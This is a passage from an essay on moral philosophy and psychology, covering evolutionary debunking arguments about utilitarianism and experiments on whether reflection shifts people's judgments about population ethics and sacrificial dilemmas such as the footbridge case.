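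Caviola and Greene mention experiments in which people favoured members of their own group even though the experimenters had formed the groups arbitrarily, for instance by colour preference. Few people would say that someone who likes the same colour as you has a stronger claim on your help. If loyalty to compatriots feels much the same, we might wonder whether it is based on anything more important. A defender could reply that compatriots, unlike people who share a favourite colour, pay taxes into the same system and live under laws they make together. That might justify some favouritism, though perhaps not as much as people feel.

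The case against favouring one's children is weaker, because parenthood passes Greene's own test, which personal force fails. If a friend rang you from the edge of a pond, able to save only one of two drowning children, you would certainly think it relevant that one was his daughter. Natural selection may explain why parents feel as they do, but adoptive parents who share no genes with their children feel bound to them as well. They are responding to a relationship, and most people who believe in parental duties think that relationships create those duties.

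A utilitarian needn't want parents to stop feeling this way. Caviola and Greene say that most people are psychologically unable to be completely impartial, and that a sensible utilitarian would adopt rules and habits that come close to the ideal. Children probably do better with parents who love them more than they love strangers. But this argument justifies the father's choice by its good results, and he would probably say that he owed it to his child to save her even if the results were slightly worse.

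### Whether concern for everyone escapes

Singer thinks evolution, so far a problem for opponents of utilitarianism, isn't one for utilitarians. He argues that if natural selection gave us no general love of humanity, it can't be the source of the belief that one death is less tragic than five, whoever the people are. He suggests that this belief is a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's axiom that any one individual's good matters as much as any other's from the point of view of the universe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed the argument in 2012. Chappell and Meissner summarise it as the claim that views permitting partiality are especially open to evolutionary debunking, while impartial views are more likely to come from undistorted reasoning.

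Someone who acted on a belief in complete impartiality would have given strangers food that her own children could have eaten, so it is hard to see how the belief could have helped her leave descendants. But a belief may also be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and being a by-product doesn't make it true. Berker quotes Greene's remark that inclinations arising as evolutionary by-products are unlikely to match any independent moral truth. As Berker says, that is as much a problem for utilitarian inclinations as for deontological ones. He also rejects Singer's choice between judgments we owe to evolution and judgments with a rational basis. Our ability to do mathematics presumably evolved, yet mathematical beliefs still have a rational basis.

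Kahane has raised two more specific problems. One develops his point, mentioned earlier, that the belief that pain is bad also has an evolutionary explanation. If such explanations discredit our beliefs about what welfare is, utilitarians may be left with a duty to maximise something without knowing what it is. A blog post on Econlib (2014) makes the point more bluntly. Evolution strongly favours creatures who think life is better than death. If calm reflection can restore our confidence in that belief, why can't it restore our confidence that we shouldn't kill an innocent man on a bridge?

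The other problem Kahane raises is that impartial concern may have grown out of partial concern. People begin by caring about their relatives and neighbours, notice that strangers suffer in the same way, and extend their concern until it includes everyone. If the concern they began with was an evolutionary accident, reasoning from it can't make the result trustworthy, even if each step is reasonable.

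Chappell and Meissner reply that a belief can have two explanations. We may think pain is bad both because evolution made us think so and because we can plainly see that it is bad when we consider it. In that case, the evolutionary explanation doesn't undermine the belief. They think deontological principles have much less independent support. Suppose Jack could kill one innocent person to prevent five similar killings by others. An impartial onlooker should presumably hope that he does, because she should want there to be one killing rather than five. A deontologist must then say she should hope that Jack acts wrongly. That is odd, though perhaps no odder than being glad that a burglar broke into a house where he happened to put out a fire.

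The reply gives utilitarians a consistent position, but they can no longer use evolutionary explanations to distinguish their beliefs from their opponents', since both have one. The difference is now that utilitarians find the badness of pain self-evident and the wrongness of pushing doubtful. Someone who finds both self-evident can use the same reply to defend both. Chappell and Meissner concede that debunking arguments are unlikely to move anyone who already finds the opposing view independently plausible.

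### Deciding what to do when every theory is in doubt

In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) grant for the sake of argument that evolution casts doubt on our beliefs about welfare, and ask what difference this would make to someone deciding what to do. A debunking argument should lower that person's confidence in a belief, but never to zero, if only because the argument might be mistaken.

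Mogensen and MacAskill imagine that a villain will electrocute two people unless a woman electrocutes one. She isn't sure whether to believe utilitarianism, which requires her to electrocute the one, or a deontological theory that forbids it. Suppose each theory gives a score of 25 to the option it favours and 5 to the other. If pain is neither good nor bad, the choice doesn't matter on either theory, and both options score 15. Mogensen and MacAskill assume that she should choose the option with the higher expected score, which is the average of its scores weighted by the probability of each view.

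| | Probability of utilitarianism | Probability that pain is bad | Electrocute one | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 99% | 11.04 | 18.96 |
| Deontology debunked | 70% | 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| Badness of pain debunked too | 70% | 30% | 16.2 | 13.8 |

Debunking deontology reverses her decision. Debunking the belief that pain is bad narrows the gap between her options, but it can't reverse the decision again while that belief has any probability above zero, because if pain doesn't matter, she loses nothing by acting as if it does.

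This depends on deontology having no objection to harmless electrocution. Many deontologists would say that electrocuting someone without his consent violates his rights even if pain isn't bad. Mogensen and MacAskill therefore consider a version in which, if pain doesn't matter, deontology gives 20 to refusing and 10 to electrocuting. With utilitarianism still at 70 per cent, she should then refuse once the probability that pain is bad falls below 3/11, or about 27 per cent. So doubts about welfare can matter when rights are at stake. They matter less in disputes about how to weigh one person's welfare against another's, such as whether a parent may give extra weight to her child's, since both positions require that welfare matters.

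Mogensen and MacAskill argue that debunking our ordinary beliefs about welfare would not support bizarre alternatives, as a critic might worry. Natural selection would hardly have led us to believe that pain is good for us, so the debunking argument doesn't apply to that belief, but this gives the belief no support. We are confident that there is nothing good about having an odd number of hairs on one's left shin. Evolution needn't have given us a special disposition to think so, because there is no reason to believe the opposite. They think that if we become less sure that pain is bad, we should mostly become more confident that it is neutral.

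They then consider Kahane's suggestion that utilitarianism faces the same problem because it extends our evolved concern for relatives and neighbours. They think most rival theories stay closer to those evolved judgments, and so should lose more of our confidence. Suppose someone starts with deontology at 70 per cent and utilitarianism at 30, and debunking reduces them to 10 and 15, with the remaining 75 going to the view that nothing matters. If that view is true, it makes no difference what she does, so she can ignore it. Utilitarianism then prevails because it is more probable than deontology, although she thinks it is probably false. But if both theories had lost half their probability, deontology would still be ahead, at 35 to 15.

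Moving further from a discredited starting point probably doesn't make a theory safer. Suppose a traveller tells Ruth that one village has a well, and she infers that every village in the region has one. If she finds out that he made it up, she should stop relying on both beliefs, and the general one was always less certain. Utilitarianism would be more credible than its rivals only if it had more support from elsewhere. Singer thinks it does, because he thinks reason alone can show that everyone's good matters equally. Someone who doubts that has no reason to expect deontology to lose more credibility than utilitarianism.

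### How far each argument reaches

If an argument against the belief that one must not push the stranger relies only on that belief's evolutionary origin, it applies equally to the belief that pain is bad. Kahane is therefore right that it can't be used to attack only the opponents of utilitarianism. The argument leads to Street's dilemma for realism, and if it works at all, it threatens every evaluative belief that we hold as realists. If we add that evolved beliefs are acceptable when they are also self-evident, utilitarians may keep the belief that pain is bad, but others may keep whatever seems self-evident to them.

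The argument from unfamiliar cases is more selective. Few things are more familiar than pain, so the argument doesn't undermine our belief that pain is bad. But looking after one's own children is just as familiar, so the argument also gives us no reason to distrust the intuition that we may favour them. At most it discredits quick reactions to strange cases, which may include some that utilitarians welcome, such as the reaction that it is fine to send the trolley round the loop.

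The argument from personal force is the most selective of all, since hardly anyone thinks it matters whose muscles supply the force, and utilitarians don't need to think so. It discredits part of the reluctance to push the stranger without casting doubt on the badness of pain or the importance of other people. But it also leaves most other objections to utilitarianism untouched. If the surgeon in the organ case could press a button to have a machine do the killing, she would need no personal force, and most people would presumably still say that she must not press it.

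## Whether reflection moves people towards total utilitarian judgments

Psychologists can test Greene's theory. If people refuse to push the stranger because of an automatic emotional response, and approve of pushing him when they reason, then more of them should approve when they think harder. Similarly, if people's aversion to Z is a hasty reaction, careful thought should weaken it.

### Quick and careful answers about populations

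The most direct evidence about populations comes from nine experiments by Caviola and colleagues, with 5,776 participants in all. In one, people compared pairs of civilisations whose members had a welfare level between −100 and +100. The researchers told some participants to answer quickly and follow their first gut reaction. They told the others to think "long and hard", adding that they might or might not end up agreeing with that reaction.

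Each participant compared a civilisation of 1,000 people with five larger ones. Some participants were told that everyone was happy, at +100 in the small civilisation and at a lower level in the larger ones. Others were told that everyone was unhappy, at −100 in the small civilisation and less unhappy in the larger ones. The table gives the average answers. An answer of 7 means the civilisation with the better total is definitely better, 1 means the one with the better average is definitely better, and 4 means they are equally good.

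| Larger civilisation | Happy, quick | Happy, careful | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

People who answered carefully were closer to the total view in every comparison. Their overall average was about 4.0, against 3.5 for those who answered quickly, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = .007). The instructions accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers (partial eta squared .02).

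Even after careful thought, people on average preferred a population of 1,000 at welfare level 100 to a population of a billion at level 50. The average answer rose from 2.91 to 3.55 but stayed below the neutral point. This is weak evidence that a little more thought would make Z attractive.

The change from 4.79 to 5.04 is away from the middle of the scale, so greater uncertainty after careful thought can't explain it. Greater uncertainty could explain the change from 2.91 to 3.55, since uncertain people tend to choose the middle.

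It is less clear that the careful participants were paying more attention to the number of people. If they had begun multiplying population by welfare, increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion should have affected their answers much more than it affected the quick ones. For happy populations, it raised the careful answers by 0.27 and the quick ones by 0.20, which is hardly a difference. For unhappy populations, it raised the careful answers by 1.03 and the quick ones by 0.68. Perhaps careful thought made people a little more willing to accept lower average welfare without making them much more sensitive to population size.

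Some people also misunderstood the scale. The researchers recruited 622 people and excluded 159 who did not know that someone at level 0 would feel neither good nor bad. Of these, 96 thought such a person would be extremely unhappy. Anyone who thinks this will picture a life at 0.2 as dreadful, the mistake Huemer suspected people of making about Z. But the results had the same pattern when the researchers included these 159 people, so the mistake can't explain the general preference for higher averages.

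### Can people calculate the totals?

Participants may prefer the civilisation with the higher average happiness because they don't notice the totals. Caviola and colleagues asked 825 people about civilisations such as one with 4,000 people at a happiness level of +60 and another with 6,000 at +40, which both total 240,000. People who saw happy populations clearly preferred the smaller one, with an average answer of 2.28 on a similar scale.

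When the researchers then asked about the totals, only 47 per cent of all participants said they were equal. Of those who saw happy populations, 35 per cent could calculate the total for the first civilisation, as could 26 per cent of those who saw unhappy ones. About a third gave the individual welfare level as the total, apparently without multiplying by the number of people.

People who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly had the same preference, so it doesn't seem to come from a simple error that reflection could remove. But the preference isn't strong evidence against the total view. The totals are equal, so someone who cared mainly about the total could still use the average to break the tie.

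### Too many happy people

In another experiment, 402 people compared equally happy civilisations that differed only in size. The larger one is always better on the total view, whereas size makes no difference on the average view. Participants answered on a scale up to 7, with higher answers favouring the larger civilisation. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (average answer 5.12) and, less strongly, 10 million to 1 million (4.33), but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion (3.71).

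Scale insensitivity would explain why people are indifferent to billions more people, but not why they prefer a smaller population. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million. By that standard A is far too big, and Z is a thousand times bigger than A.

Participants may have been worried about crowding. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and provided several planets like Earth, and the researchers excluded people who didn't accept this, but several remaining participants still mentioned crowding in their comments. Preferences for larger populations declined similarly when everyone's life was neutral, from 4.65 for the smallest pair to 3.48 for the largest, which also suggests that people objected to the size itself. If they were imagining crowded cities, their judgment rests on a factual mistake about the example,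 and reading more carefully might correct it.

People can see adding a happy person as an improvement. In a separate experiment, 175 people rated the change when one very happy person joined either an empty world or a world of 10 billion people with neutral lives. The mean rating was 5.64 for the empty world and 4.74 for the populated one, where 4 means no change. On the total view, the improvement is the same in both worlds, while on the average view it is almost zero in the populated one. The ratings fall between these two predictions.

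### Adding unhappy people to an unhappy world

The limits of a brief instruction to reflect are clearest in an experiment on a case where most philosophers think the average view is wrong. Of the 482 participants, 245 compared a civilisation of 1,000 people, each with a welfare level of −100, with one containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90. The second civilisation has almost twice as much suffering but slightly higher average welfare. The other participants judged similar cases with happy people.

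People who answered quickly preferred the civilisation with more suffering, averaging 3.30 on the scale where 7 favours the better total. Those told to reflect still preferred it, averaging 3.65. Across all comparisons of this kind, reflection moved answers towards the total view about as much as in the earlier experiment. When the researchers analysed happy and unhappy populations separately, the change was statistically significant for happy populations (0.30 standard deviations) but not for unhappy ones (0.21).

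Yet when the researchers asked a general question, participants said that adding new unhappy people is bad, even if those people are less unhappy than average. More than a third of those who considered unhappy populations judged the particular cases in line with the average view, then answered the general question in line with the total view.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people looking at two civilisations side by side judge each as a whole, and don't think of the second as the first with extra suffering. Philosophers who discuss the average view have that connection pointed out to them. The participants were only told to think harder, and most apparently didn't notice it.

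The small effect of the instruction is therefore a poor guide to what longer reflection would do. Argument has already led nearly all philosophers to reject the average view in such cases, though they still disagree about Z.

People who notice a conflict between a principle and a case must decide which to give up. Philipp Schoenegger and Ben Grodeck ran an experiment on reflective equilibrium in population ethics, listed on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, which they summed up as "concrete over abstract". If people usually resolve such conflicts in favour of the concrete case, someone who recoils from Z but likes the principle that welfare adds up would probably abandon the principle.

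### What an instruction to reflect can show

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so there is reason to think the instructions changed people's answers, but it is harder to say how. Both groups had special instructions, so careful thought may have moved one group towards the total view, or haste may have moved the other away from it. Warning people not to follow their gut reaction blindly may also have hinted that the reaction was wrong, and some participants might then have changed their answers to please the researchers.

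The way the cases were presented probably matters too. The descriptions gave each civilisation's average welfare, but participants had to multiply to find the total. Caviola and colleagues say that intuition might favour the total if it were easier to see. One could test this by giving people each civilisation's total welfare and leaving them to work out the average. If reflection then moved people towards the average view, its effect in the original experiment would have been to make them consider whichever figure was harder to see, not to reveal an attraction to totals.

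The participants were also all Americans recruited online, and nobody checked whether their new views would last. In The Unjournal's summary of two expert evaluations it commissioned, David Reinstein calls the research a strong start that needs more work before we can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

### Thinking harder about the footbridge

Researchers have done far more experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2008) reports an influential one. While participants read and answered dilemmas like the footbridge case, digits scrolled across the screen, and they had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This second task was the cognitive load, which used up some of their attention. According to *Low Levels of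 Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, it slowed utilitarian judgments but didn't affect the others.

We would expect this if utilitarian judgments need more controlled thought. But people can take longer to reach an answer without changing it, and for our purposes it matters more whether people who can think freely approve of the sacrifice more often.

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried to make participants reflect by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants who took the test before reading the dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers, perhaps because they had learned from it to distrust their first thought.

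Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results, according to Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*. A large experiment in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers to 48.6 per cent of the dilemmas and the other group to 45.3 per cent. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one Greene's theory implies. In a separate experiment with 311 people, cognitive load made no significant difference either. Houston (2010), in *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere*, used three tasks in four online experiments and also found no interference.

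Some experiments do support Greene. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* mentions several in which people gave fewer utilitarian answers while trying to remember a pattern of dots or a string of digits. Because the results are mixed, it helps to look at all of them together.

In 68 studies with 14,003 participants, encouraging or hindering thought had a pooled average effect of 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene expects. The studies used instructions, reasoning tests, time limits, distracting tasks, stress or lack of sleep. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.12, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = .057). If half of people would otherwise approve of a sacrifice, an effect of this size would raise the proportion to about 52 or 53 per cent.

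The true effect may be smaller still, because small studies with results that contradict the theory seem to be missing from the published literature. One standard correction for this reduces the estimate to −0.02. Another gives −0.11, though it is known to overcorrect. The estimate is only 0.03 for dilemmas like the footbridge alone, which should suit the theory best.

A defender of Greene could say that many of the experiments failed to change how much people thought. In the studies where a check showed that the method had worked, the average effect was 0.11, which was statistically significant but not significantly different from the effect in the other studies. A small effect of reflection therefore remains possible. But if most of the experiments didn't change how much people thought, they aren't evidence that reflection leads to utilitarian answers either.

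### People whose first answer is utilitarian

Someone can also give a utilitarian answer without overcoming any contrary reaction. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this in 2019 by asking people to answer each dilemma twice, first with little time and while remembering a pattern of dots, then when they could think without distraction. Most of those who ended with a utilitarian answer had given it the first time.

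So these people mostly weren't correcting an emotional error. *Dual processes and moral conflict* presents evidence that people who refuse the sacrifice are intuitively sensitive to the utilitarian side of the dilemma, so they may not be ignoring the numbers. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* suggests that reflective and intuitive people may differ from the beginning of a judgment.

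A quick answer could still be the result of earlier reflection. A chess master often sees a good move at once because she has studied thousands of games, and someone who has thought about ethics for years may see a dilemma differently from a beginner. Giving people a few more seconds wouldn't reveal the effects of those years.

### Allowed to push, or required to

People who score well on tests of reflection tend to give more utilitarian answers, and this correlation has been easier to replicate than the experimental effects. But Gouiran and Cova point out that most studies ask only whether the sacrifice is acceptable. A total utilitarian thinks pushing the stranger is required, not just acceptable, if it would bring about the best available outcome.

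In two studies by Edward Royzman and colleagues, people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to say that the sacrifice was permissible but optional (correlations of .17 and .29). They weren't more likely to say that it was required (−.03 and −.13), and their scores were almost uncorrelated with whether they would be willing to do it themselves (.04).

Perhaps reflective people see more considerations on both sides and hesitate to condemn either choice. Gouiran and Cova think this is only part of the explanation, because reflective people also seem more lenient when there is little to say in a wrongdoer's defence. They wrote short stories about people doing minor wrongs with no good excuse, and gave them to 455 participants in one study and 428 in another. More reflective participants judged the wrongdoers less harshly, and this leniency statistically accounted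 for a link between reflection and approval of sacrifices. This correlation can't show that reflection makes people lenient, but leniency could explain the link even if it has nothing to do with maximising welfare.

Leniency can also take people further from utilitarianism. Gouiran and Cova mention studies in which people read about a man who could have given most of his fortune to charity but chose not to. More reflective people were less likely to condemn him. If approving of a sacrifice counts as moving towards total utilitarianism, then not condemning this man counts as moving away from it, since total utilitarians think a rich man should give his money away if it would do more good elsewhere.

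Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports an effect in the other direction. In this study, thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as a rule against killing, but no more sensitive to consequences. Greene's theory would predict the opposite. Perhaps "reflection" covers activities with different effects. People may notice that five is more than one when they check a sum, but notice how hard a killing is to justify when they are asked to justify one.

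### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

An egoist who reads about the footbridge might say that pushing the stranger is acceptable, because he cares only about himself and has no particular objection to it. A utilitarian says the same because she cares equally about all six people. Researchers who count both answers as "utilitarian" can't tell the egoist from the utilitarian.

In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) investigated whether people who endorse sacrificing one person to save several do so out of impartial concern for others. In their first study, 194 people judged four dilemmas, including the footbridge, and answered questions about their personalities. They also rated business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year. Those who endorsed more sacrifices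 tended to be more tolerant of the misconduct (a correlation of .25) and to score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits (.29), which included a statement expressing indifference to life's losers.

These correlations are modest. A correlation of .29 means that one measure accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other, so we can't infer that someone who would push the stranger is a psychopath. Kahane and colleagues also acknowledge that a sincere utilitarian might care less than other people about conventional rules of business.

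They therefore measured impartial concern more directly. For example, they asked people to imagine receiving an unexpected bonus and say how much they would give anonymously to a charity that helps people in the developing world. Willingness to sacrifice one person was not associated with impartial concern, even when the researchers took antisocial tendencies into account. It was associated with more egocentric attitudes and with identifying less with humanity as a whole.

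According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, the same research consistently finds either no relation or a negative one between approving of sacrifices and impartial concern. The paper also discusses people who gave a kidney to a stranger, a clear example of impartial generosity. Compared with other people, they had a larger right amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and were better at recognising fear in faces. Studies of psychopathy have found the reverse. So the emotional responses that may stop people from pushing the stranger could be part of what leads others to give up a lot to help strangers.

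Ordinary people's answers to these dilemmas aren't very impartial either. *Sidetracked by trolleys* notes that their willingness to sacrifice someone depends heavily on whether the people involved are compatriots or foreigners, and whether they are relatives or strangers. They are also more willing to sacrifice someone if they themselves would benefit.

Utilitarianism could be true even if nobody accepted it, so none of this is an objection to it. The lack of correlation among hundreds of ordinary people also doesn't show that the two attitudes are unrelated in everyone. Peter Singer, for example, thinks that we should push the stranger and that we should give much more to the distant poor, and for him both judgments follow from the same concern for welfare.

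But it does mean that reflection could change one attitude without changing the other. Valerio Capraro, Jim Everett and Brian Earp tested this in 2019 by prompting people to rely on intuition, which made them less willing to approve of harming one person to help others but no less impartial. If that is right, impartial concern for strangers is no more a product of careful thought than of intuition, at least over the few minutes an experiment lasts. There is much less research on this than on the footbridge case, so it would be unwise to put much weight on this result.

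Judging that a population's existence would be good may also differ from being willing to create it. In preliminary studies by Caviola and colleagues, people required more happiness relative to suffering when asked whether they would press a button to create a population than when asked only whether its existence would be good. Differences in wording may explain part of this gap. But someone persuaded by reflection that Z is better than A might still hesitate to create Z.
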